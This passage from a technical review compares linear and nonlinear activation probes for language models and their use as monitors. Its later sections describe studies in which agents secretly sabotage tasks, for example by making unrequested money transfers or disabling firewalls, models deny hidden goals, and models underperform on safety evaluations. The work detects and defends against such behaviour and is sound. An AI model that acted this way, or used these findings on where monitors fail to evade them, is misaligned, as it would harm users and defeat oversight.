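A linear probe has this difficulty only where the model has not already combined the features. If a later layer computes that the reply is a lie and adds the result along a separate direction, a linear probe can read it there. This probably happened with Poulis and colleagues' negated statements, which linear probes classified correctly only in the middle layers. Probing every layer, as the 2016 method does, therefore provides some of the benefit of adding a hidden layer to the probe.

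### The MLP, polynomial and covariance probes

An MLP probe with m hidden units computes

score = v·ReLU(Ux + c) + b

where U has one row of weights per hidden unit. Each unit responds only on one side of its own boundary, so the probe can bend its decision boundary wherever the training data require it.

The truncated polynomial probe, which Oldfield and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), instead adds higher powers to the linear score:

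score = b + w·x + Σ_{k=2}^{K} Σ_{r=1}^{R} λ_{kr} (u_{kr}·x)^k

An activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct products of two coordinates. The formula uses only R learned directions per power, so it doesn't need a separate weight for each product. One squared term is enough for the example above, since (x₁ + x₂)² is 4 for truthful replies and 0 for lies. Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in order of power and keep the earlier ones fixed, so a monitor can stop after the linear score in clear cases and calculate higher terms only in doubtful ones. On two datasets of safe and harmful text, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, these probes matched or outperformed MLP probes of the same size.

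A covariance probe reads how features vary together across the tokens of a text. Dooms, Wang and Pearce described it in 2026 in *Covariance-based sequence pooling*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives the formula. The probe projects each activation onto k learned directions l_i and another k directions r_j, then averages their products over the N tokens:

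C_ij = (1/N) Σ_t (l_i·x_t)(r_j·x_t)

The score is a weighted sum of the k² entries of C, plus a constant. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Mean pooling turns both texts into (0, 0), but the average product of the coordinates is 1 for the first text and −1 for the second, so a covariance probe can distinguish them.

For activations of 4,096 numbers, typical sizes are:

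| Probe | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Polynomial, second order, R = 64 | (R + 1)(d + 1) | 266,305 |
| Covariance, k = 64 | 2dk + k² + 1 | 528,385 |
| MLP, m = 256 | m(d + 2) + 1 | 1,049,089 |

Training is no longer convex for any of the nonlinear probes.

### Reading a property or learning it

A sufficiently powerful probe could learn a task from any representation that preserves the input. Researchers who use probes for diagnosis have long treated this as a reason to keep them simple. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the problem.

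Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as an adverb. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

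selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on real tags and 70% on random ones has a selectivity of 27 points. Another that scores 97% and 93% has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model. Unlike the random labels in Boppana and colleagues' check, the random tags carry over to the test set, because the same words recur there.

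In tests on ELMo, adding hidden layers to a probe hardly improved tagging accuracy but greatly reduced selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but were substantially less selective.

Selectivity depends on the choice of control task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how much effort a probe needs to learn the labels. In their setup, a hypothetical sender and receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on this batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, in which a label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. They retrain the probe after every batch. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

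Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent in batches of 100, 100, 300 and 500. The first batch takes 100 bits. If the property is easy to read, the later batches might need 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 240 bits. If the probe has to learn the task gradually, they might need 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 420 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so their final accuracy would not show the difference.

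Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected to the preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation A contains about a label Y, then the cross-entropy of any probe gives a lower bound:

I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

A better probe tightens this bound, and a deliberately weak one only understates the information. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also pointed to the data processing inequality, which had led Alain and Bengio to study linear separability instead of information. The dispute is mostly about what a probe should measure. To test whether a layer has made a property easy to use, researchers have to restrict the probe, and their choice of restriction partly determines what counts as easy.

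For a detector, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe combined "the previous answer was accurate" with "the reply is No", as long as the result is correct on new cases. Testing the probe on words it had never seen would also directly reveal the memorization that Hewitt and Liang exposed. Extra capacity can still harm a detector, because it gives the probe more ways to fit peculiarities of its training set.

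### Truth in negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann had found that MLP probes for truth failed on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether the probes or the models caused this failure. They compared an MLP with three linear probes: logistic regression, the difference of means, and a linear support vector machine, which finds the separator with the widest margin. They trained each probe on affirmative statements about one of six topics, such as cities or chemical symbols, and tested it on the negations of the same statements.

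The results depended mainly on the model. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the differences between the four probes were negligible. Bao and colleagues applied the same lenient standard to all the probes, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

The MLP had little chance to use its extra capacity here. An affirmative training set contains no examples of "not", so the probe cannot learn from it how negation should change its answer. A hidden layer can represent exclusive-or, but it learns to do so only if both features vary in the training data. The choice of layer also favoured linear probes, because Bao and colleagues selected the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. This ratio is zero in the exclusive-or example,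 so their rule would never pick a layer where only a nonlinear probe could succeed.

They also trained the probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about kinds of animal. The AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the MLP and 0.58 for the difference of means, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model. So the MLP could not work out by itself which statements were true. Alain and Bengio, in contrast, found that random layers improved probes on handwritten digits. The pixels of a digit contain everything needed to classify it, but judging whether a statement about animals is true requires knowledge that neither the statement nor a small probe contains.

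The same four probes, trained on simple statements about all the topics, also transferred to question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. On general-knowledge and trivia questions, the support vector machine was best at ranking answers and estimating their probability of being correct. However, its probabilities came from an extra calibration step that the MLP and logistic regression did not have, so the probabilities were not compared on equal terms. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple supervised probes are expressive enough to find the truth direction when a model represents it distinctly. Their evidence supports this for short factual statements at the layers they chose.

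### Predicting whether a forecast is right

The correctness of a model's forecast is harder to read from its activations than the truth of a simple fact. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, by researchers from Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, compared mean, attention and covariance pooling on this problem. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which reads news articles, reasons about a question such as who will win an election, and gives an answer with a probability. The probes predicted whether the answer was right. The researchers tried all three pooling rules at each of the model's 36 layers and at several points in its reasoning.

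Covariance pooling ranked forecasts about as well as attention pooling but estimated probabilities better. The attention probes were persistently overconfident. The researchers measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that was correct, and averages these gaps. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21. On new questions of the familiar kind, its calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's own stated probabilities. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at distinguishing correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

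The covariance probe also remained better calibrated than the model on two unfamiliar sets of questions. Its calibration error was 0.064 against the model's 0.089 on sports news, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting. However, the probe's error on the Al Jazeera questions was about three times its original level.

Two GLM models with fixed weights gave mixed results. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for the mean-pooling probe, the researchers' practical choice. The difference is about 9% of the remaining error, and the two probes read different layers. On GLM-4.5-Air, the researchers' main result was an attention probe with an AUROC of 0.783, though a linear probe had the lowest calibration error. For mathematics problems, they used a probe on the last token alone, which transferred well without covariance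 pooling. After training on one set of problems, it had an AUROC of 0.894 for predicting which answers to harder competition problems were correct, compared with 0.752 for a confidence measure based on the model's token probabilities.

Better calibration is also a weaker argument for a new probe than better ranking, because a developer can correct an overconfident probe after training by using held-out examples to rescale its scores. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve ranking. The GLM figures use uncorrected probabilities. If rescaling brings an attention probe to the same calibration error as the covariance probe, the covariance probe's main advantage in this study is that it doesn't need rescaling.

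### Lies and sabotage

The largest test of nonlinear probes is *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), in which Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for statements that a model believes to be false. Their FIBS training data contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts end in such a falsehood. About three quarters follow the pattern of the opening example: the assistant answers honestly or dishonestly, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. The label is therefore the exclusive-or of whether the first answer was honest and whether the second was "yes", and a linear probe can predict it only if the model has already combined the two.

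All the probes read the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- **Linear.** One logistic probe per layer on the last token of the reply, with the layers' outputs averaged as described earlier.
- **MLP.** The same arrangement, but each probe has 256 hidden units.
- **Covariance.** A variant of Dooms and colleagues' probe that reads every token of the final question and reply. It joins the six layers' activations into one vector per token and projects this onto 64 directions, whose average over the tokens it keeps. From another 64 directions it computes a covariance matrix, shrinks it slightly towards equal variances and takes its square root, so that a few high-variance directions do not dominate. The final score is linear in the 64 averages and 256 learned combinations of the matrix entries.
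- **Axial.** A small transformer that attends across the same tokens and then across the six layers, four times over.

For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the linear probes have 24,582 parameters in total, the MLPs 6.3 million, the covariance probe 3.2 million and the axial probe 7.3 million.

Comparing the linear and MLP probes isolates the effect of capacity, because both read the same token and average their layers in the same way. The covariance probe differs from the MLP probe in three ways at once, because it reads more tokens, reads the layers jointly and multiplies features together. None of the four probes is a linear probe that reads all these tokens, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of reading more tokens from the benefit of multiplying features.

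Typical AUROC scores were:

| Test | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out FIBS transcripts, Qwen3.5-397B | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Sabotage in SHADE-Arena, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Denial of hidden goals, median of eight models | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On the held-out transcripts, the MLPs' extra capacity alone removed 41% of the linear probes' error. The covariance probe removed 93% of the MLPs' error with half as many parameters. The linear and MLP figures in this row are averages of single-layer scores, so linear and MLP probes that combine layers would probably do somewhat better.

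The near-perfect scores are also suspicious. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the FIBS labels are wrong. If the errors are equally common in both classes, a perfect falsehood detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.993 against these labels. Unless the error estimate is too high, the larger probes' scores of 0.997 and 0.998 suggest that they also learned some patterns in how the labels were assigned. A high score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that these probes are better lie detectors.

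In a harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the probes to monitor AI agents. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an ordinary task, and in half of the episodes it also has secret instructions to do something the user did not request. For instance, an agent whose user wants to repay friends for a holiday also schedules a transfer to another account. The researchers ran nine models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K3, through 14 such scenarios. After each step they asked, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer "No." and then "Yes.", and scored the step by the difference between the probe's two outputs. They counted every step from the start of the sabotage onwards as positive.

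If an activation were the sum of a feature for sabotage and a feature for the reply, this subtraction would cancel the sabotage feature out of a linear probe's raw scores, leaving the same difference for every step. The linear probes convert their scores to probabilities before subtracting, so this argument is only approximate. Still, their high AUROC on most of the larger models suggests that those models had already combined the two features nonlinearly, leaving less for a nonlinear probe to add. On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other.

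On Kimi K3, added capacity removed 45% of the linear probes' error, and the longer-span probes removed two thirds of what was left. The gap was even wider in BashArena, where agents administer computer systems and may secretly disable a firewall or leak passwords. With every follow-up question the researchers tried, the covariance and axial probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3, while the linear and MLP probes scored 0.73 to 0.85. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not have an explanation for this. Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, which the other models normally drop, but keeping the reasoning in Nemotron-3 did not give the longer-span probes a similar lead.

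A strict threshold gives a less orderly picture. At a false positive rate of 1% in SHADE-Arena, the probes caught these shares of the sabotage steps:

| Model | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
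| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.6% | 0.9% | 14.0% | 7.2% |

The covariance probe caught the most sabotage on five of the nine models, including Qwen3.5-397B, where it caught 73.0% and the MLPs caught 21.8%. The axial probe was best on two models, and the MLP and linear probes were best on one each. Nemotron-3 Ultra is the clearest case of a gain disappearing on unfamiliar data. On its held-out FIBS transcripts, both longer-span probes scored above 0.997 and the linear probes averaged 0.969, but on the unfamiliar data the linear probes caught 50% more sabotage than either longer-span probe.

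The linear and MLP baselines were also not fully trained. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried four learning rates, and the linear loss fell from 0.620 at the lowest to 0.339 at the highest, so a higher rate might have worked better. They acknowledge that a wider search would probably have improved both baselines. The final probes trained for up to six passes through the data instead of one, which should have made up for some of this. The MLP settings suited Kimi K3 particularly poorly because they were chosen on Qwen3.5-397B. Better settings raised the MLP's held-out AUROC on Kimi K3 from 0.917 to 0.946, so the 45% attributed to capacity on that model is a low estimate, and the gain attributed to the longer span is too high.

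### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on statements that someone can recognize as false only by knowing what the model believes. In one test, they established a model's consistent answer to a multiple-choice question, then used a hint to make it choose another. The covariance and axial probes consistently beat the linear and MLP probes at recognizing when an answer contradicted the model's belief. With a threshold set on FIBS, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of these answers on the seven more capable models and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest ones. With the model's reasoning removed, the linear and MLP probes never caught more than 42%. On the two weakest models, however, the longer-span probes were unusable at this threshold because they flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

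Probe capacity made almost no difference to ranking when the subject was Chinese political censorship. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but their thresholds transferred very differently. With thresholds taken from FIBS, the covariance and axial probes caught all the deceptive answers on Kimi K3, while the MLPs caught 43% and the linear probes 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer. A developer with some censorship examples could have removed much of this gap by lowering the linear probes' threshold.

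The remaining test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One invents citations on questions about AI safety, and another silently assumes that the user is a woman. After each denial, the researchers asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" The four kinds of probe had almost the same median AUROC, between 0.89 and 0.91. On the model that assumes a female user, the linear probes did best, at 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the MLPs and 0.81 for the axial probe.

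Without the follow-up question, the axial probe had a clear advantage. Applied to the denial itself, with the model's reasoning left in, it reached a median of 0.94 across seven of these models, while single-layer linear probes reached between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe also read six layers instead of one, so its longer span may not explain the whole advantage. But asking the model about its own answer may concentrate the relevant evidence at the last token, where a linear probe can read it. A developer who can add such a question may have much less need for a more complicated probe.

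## Separating gains in the probe from gains in the model and the data

A follow-up question can make a linear probe more useful without any change to the probe. Better language models and training examples can do the same, and both have improved greatly since Alain and Bengio's experiments. When a probe from 2026 detects something that an earlier one would have missed, its design may explain only part of the improvement. To measure that part, researchers have to train both probes on the same model with the same examples.

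### Dividing the credit

Suppose a researcher tries two probes on two models and gets these AUROC scores:

| | 2016 method | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Newer model | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Replacing both the model and the probe raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95. If we replace the probe first, the probe contributes 0.05 and the model 0.10. If we replace the model first, the probe contributes only 0.02 and the model 0.13. Neither order is more correct. The probe's contribution is similar on both models if we measure it as the share of remaining error removed, which is 25% on the older model and 29% on the newer one.

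The first and last scores alone aren't enough for either calculation. Training data adds a third factor, so a full comparison of old and new probes, models and data needs eight combinations. This is practical because running the models takes most of the compute. Once a researcher has stored the activations, as Alain and Bengio did, training more probes on them takes little. But most studies vary one factor at a time, so their results may not hold for other models and data.

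### Five classifiers on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared five standard classifiers on the same activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether a piece of code is written in Python. Every classifier read the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and trained on up to 1,024 examples. The test sets contained 1,945 examples on average. The classifiers were:

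- **Logistic regression** with an L2 penalty.
- **Principal component regression**, which reduces the activation to at most 100 components and then fits a logistic regression without a penalty.
- **Nearest neighbours**, which classifies a new activation according to the labels of the most similar training activations.
- **Boosted trees**, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.
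- **An MLP** with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units.

The researchers tried ten settings for each classifier and selected one using validation data. Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC. This tally treats a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.1.

The search also favored logistic regression. Ten values are enough to tune its single penalty, but the boosted trees had eight settings and the MLP had four, so ten random combinations covered only a small part of their search spaces. A longer search might have helped the nonlinear classifiers. But with more coordinates than training examples, a linear probe can usually separate the training classes already, so a more flexible classifier has no training errors left to remove.

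Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether passing the activations through a sparse autoencoder would improve probing. They kept the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them. To measure what these probes added to the five ordinary classifiers, they selected the method with the best validation score for each task and recorded its test score, first choosing among the ordinary classifiers alone and then among both kinds of probe.

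A sparse-autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can make the result worse because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful improvement with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when positives made up 5% to 95% of the data. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are deliberately corrupted, so for that case they compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

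They had hoped that interpretable features would transfer better to unfamiliar data, but logistic regression usually did better in eight tests with altered inputs. In one task, the probe had to recognize the phrase "living room". The most relevant feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation. It responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

### A gain that belonged to pooling

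In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that sparse-autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. For the sparse-autoencoder probes, they took the largest value of each feature over all the tokens in a text. For the ordinary probe, they took the largest value of each activation coordinate. Taking the largest value of each coordinate can make a poor baseline because the resulting vector may resemble none of the tokens, as in the earlier example of (3, 0) and (0, 3).

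Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much the baseline mattered when comparing sparse-autoencoder probes with ordinary ones. The sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets when every probe read only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when they could use the maximum over all tokens while the ordinary probes still read only the last, and fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use attention pooling. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in the paper's full table, although the text mentions 60. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from reading more tokens.

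We can also use that table to compare attention pooling with the last token for the same model and training tasks. Averaged over the 46 datasets, the last-token logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.934 and the attention probe 0.940, so attention closes about 8% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The attention probe scores higher on 18 datasets, lower on 21, and the same to three decimal places on the other seven.

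The average combines datasets with very different results. Attention raised AUROC from 0.722 to 0.812 for detecting hate speech and from 0.780 to 0.872 for recognizing places in Manhattan. But it lowered AUROC from 0.961 to 0.935 for recognizing journalists and from 0.959 to 0.928 for singers. On many other datasets, probing the last token already gave an AUROC above 0.99, which left almost nothing to improve.

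### The open-data test

Kramár and colleagues reported a much larger gain when they tested their Gemini probes on some of these tasks. They also used Gemma-2-9B and trained each of their own probes from 100 random seeds. For comparison, they took the logistic regression scores directly from Kantamneni and colleagues. The results for nine tasks, with the median over seeds for Kramár and colleagues' two probes, were:

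| Task | Their own linear probe | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Technology news | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Deontology | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Politics news | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Entertainment news | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
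| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| **Median** | **0.815** | **0.951** | **0.983** |

The attention probe removes about 66% of logistic regression's error at the median. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's text gives different medians (0.944 for logistic regression and 0.975 for attention), which imply 55%. Averaging the nine rows gives 53%. Commonsense morality alone accounts for 0.11 of the total gain of 0.25 across the nine tasks.

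This comparison holds the language model fixed but changes several parts of the probe at once. Logistic regression uses only the last token, while Kramár and colleagues' attention probe uses all the tokens, passes each activation through a small two-layer network and combines ten attention heads. An earlier attention probe by Kantamneni and colleagues lacked the network and the extra heads. On commonsense morality, the last-token probe scored 0.833, Kantamneni and colleagues' probe 0.860 and Kramár and colleagues' probe 0.94, so attention alone accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement on that task. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the added network may explain the rest, but they did not train the same probe without it.

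Their own linear probe was a much weaker baseline because it had the same unsuitable training settings as in the Gemini experiment. Its median AUROC is 0.169 lower than the attention probe's. Fitting the linear probe with ordinary logistic regression instead closes 0.137 of that gap, or about four fifths, and the switch to attention accounts for the rest. The two steps are closer in size when measured by error, since the better fit removes 74% of the error and attention then removes 66% of what remains.

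The weak baseline also affects the paper's comparison of architecture and seed. Kramár and colleagues report that the choice of architecture matters about ten times as much as the choice of seed, because their attention probe beats their linear probe by 0.109 on one summary of the scores, while the best seed beats the median seed by an average of 0.011. If the linear probe is instead the logistic regression from the table, the gap is 0.032, about three times the benefit of the best seed.

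Tuning may not explain all of the difference between the two linear probes, since Kramár and colleagues' probe averages activations over tokens. That probe beats logistic regression on technology and entertainment news even though it was poorly trained, which suggests that the average activation is the better input for those tasks. A well-tuned logistic regression on average activations might therefore have come closer to the attention probe, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

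More elaborate pooling did not improve results on these tasks. The median was 0.983 for both ordinary attention and the probe from the automated search, and 0.979 for rolling attention. The probe from the search and rolling attention had both beaten ordinary attention on the Gemini cyber-misuse test, mainly because that test has very long prompts. In these tasks, the test examples resembled the training examples, and Kramár and colleagues accept that ordinary attention may be the best choice in such cases.

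### The same probe on different models

A probe can only detect what the model has computed. In the clearest demonstration, by Bao and colleagues, logistic regression got a perfect score on Llama-3.1-8B but scored at chance on a copy with random weights.

Results can also differ between two trained models of similar size. In the same researchers' test on negated statements, the newer Llama-3.1-8B gave better results than Llama-2-7B. It has only slightly more parameters, so the improvement probably comes more from its training than from its size.

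Sun and colleagues' all-layer probes for tool use covered a wider range of sizes:

| Change of model | AUROC | Remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B | 0.894 to 0.948 | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B | 0.948 to 0.952 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B | 0.927 to 0.936 | 12% |

The first increase in model size helped far more than the others. However, a task counted as needing a tool only if the model failed it without one, so changing the model also changed the labels. The probe grew too, because a larger model has more layers and more numbers in each activation. These results therefore don't isolate how clearly each model represents the need for a tool.

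McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and found that the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors regardless of the probed model's size. Gemma comes from a different model family, so its results reflect more than size. Comparing separate studies is even harder. On one of the same test sets, no probe that Bajwa and Poesio trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored above 0.774, but they also used fewer training examples.

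A larger model may also reduce the number of examples a probe needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated their spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples to reach a given performance, especially in the range of 1 to 10 positive examples, though there were exceptions.

The difference of means shows how a better model could substitute for labels. Write Δ for the true difference between the class means in an activation of d numbers, and suppose that each coordinate varies independently within a class with variance v. The expected squared length of the estimation error is then dv(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The ratio of signal to error is

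‖Δ‖² / (dv(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

If a better model doubles the distance between the class means without changing d or v, this ratio quadruples. The same improvement would otherwise require four times as many examples of each class. But larger models usually have a larger d, which adds error, so the extra separation has to outweigh that error.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment doesn't show whether this explains their result. They kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly, so a larger model may have had a different and possibly harder set of emails. They also probed a different layer in most of the models, between layers 15 and 24, and didn't search for the best layer in each.

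The model can also change which probe looks best. If it represents a property along a clear direction that separates the classes widely, several probes can find that direction, which may be why the differences between truth probes shrank on the larger Llama models. The choice of probe can still matter on newer models, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues found their widest gap between probes on Kimi K3, one of the most capable models they tested.

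### The same model with different training data

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research studied how far deception probes generalize. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same factual statements following either an honest or a deceptive instruction, according to Bajwa and Poesio, who borrowed the design for their own deception data.

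They then tested the probes on much less artificial behaviour, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately performs badly on safety evaluations. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from ordinary transcripts unrelated to deception, but its advantage was much smaller when the negative examples were honest responses. The choice of negative examples can therefore change how much one estimator appears to improve on another, even with the same model and training data.

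A likely reason is that unrelated transcripts also differ from deceptive responses in topic and style, and logistic regression can learn to ignore some of this irrelevant variation. Closely matched honest responses differ less in these ways, so there is less to correct for.

McKenzie and colleagues measured the effect of more realistic training examples. They took a probe trained on their synthetic conversations and trained it further on a few labelled conversations, half of them high-stakes, from the same source as a test set. They did this for the four test sources that had separate development data.

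Adding just 32 such examples improved performance significantly. With more of them, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had beaten them when they were trained only on synthetic data. In this study, adding these examples evidently helped more than choosing among the three best pooling rules, which gave similar results.

Part of the benefit comes from making the test more familiar, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work better on a new source. Even with 256 real examples, adding the synthetic data to training worked better than using the real examples alone.

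On the Gemini cyber-misuse test, new data in the form of long training prompts cut the attention probe's weighted error by 33%. A new pooling rule, rolling attention, cut it by 25% without the extra resources needed to train on long prompts.

Errors in the labels can affect the measured score even more. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a widely used dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. For instance, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labelled grammatical. Human speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in the dataset's original validation, so the language models may have misjudged some of the sentences.

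Suppose that a share ε of the examples under each label is wrong and that a perfect detector gives all grammatical sentences one score and all ungrammatical ones a lower score. When we compare a random sentence labelled grammatical with one labelled ungrammatical, both labels are correct with probability (1 − ε)², and the detector ranks the pair as the labels require. Exactly one label is wrong with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and the scores are then tied, which counts as half. The measured AUROC is

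(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

If 13% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.87, and if 25% were wrong, it would score 0.75. If a refinement raised a probe's score from 0.75 to 0.80 in the second case, the probe might have learned to reproduce the errors. Correcting the test labels could raise a good probe's score by far more than most changes to the probe.

Even with accurate labels, a probe can score well by using the wrong feature. Another of the 113 tasks was to distinguish text by people from text by an earlier version of ChatGPT. The last-token logistic regression reached 0.975, but the AI-generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the same classifier on millions of tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. A better optimizer or a more flexible probe could exploit this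 shortcut more fully, and the higher score would look like better detection of AI-generated text. Removing the difference in punctuation from the training and test texts would be more useful.

### Comparing the effects

The measured effects are:

| Change | Source | Before and after | Remaining error removed | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe:** last token to attention | Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.934 to 0.940 | 8% | Number of tokens read |
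| **Probe:** logistic regression to attention with a hidden network | Kramár and colleagues | 0.951 to 0.983 | 66% | Number of tokens read, tuning |
| **Fitting:** poorly tuned linear probe to logistic regression | Kramár and colleagues | 0.815 to 0.951 | 74% | Pooling rule |
| **Model:** Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B | Sun and colleagues | 0.894 to 0.952 | 55% | Labels, size of probe |
| **Model:** random weights to trained weights | Bao and colleagues | 0.50 to 1.00 | 100% | Nothing |
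| **Data:** added long prompts | Kramár and colleagues | 3.53% to 2.38% error | 33% | Training cost |
| **Probe:** attention to rolling attention | Kramár and colleagues | 3.53% to 2.64% error | 25% | Nothing |
| **Data:** many extra negatives, with 1 to 10 positives | Tyagi and Heimersheim | AUROC up by 0.045 | Not available | Balance between classes |

Most of these percentages are not comparable. The 8% comes from an average over 46 datasets, many of them nearly solved, while the 66% comes from medians over nine datasets. The model comparisons use other tasks, and the gain they show depends on the starting model. A researcher who started with Qwen3-4B instead of Qwen3-1.7B would have concluded that a larger model hardly helps. The random-weight model is an extreme starting point that no developer would use.

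The two rows with a starting error of 3.53% are directly comparable because they use the same language model, initial probe and tests. Their gains still can't be added together, since long training prompts and rolling attention both work mainly by catching long attacks that the original probe missed. After one is applied, few of those errors remain for the other to fix.
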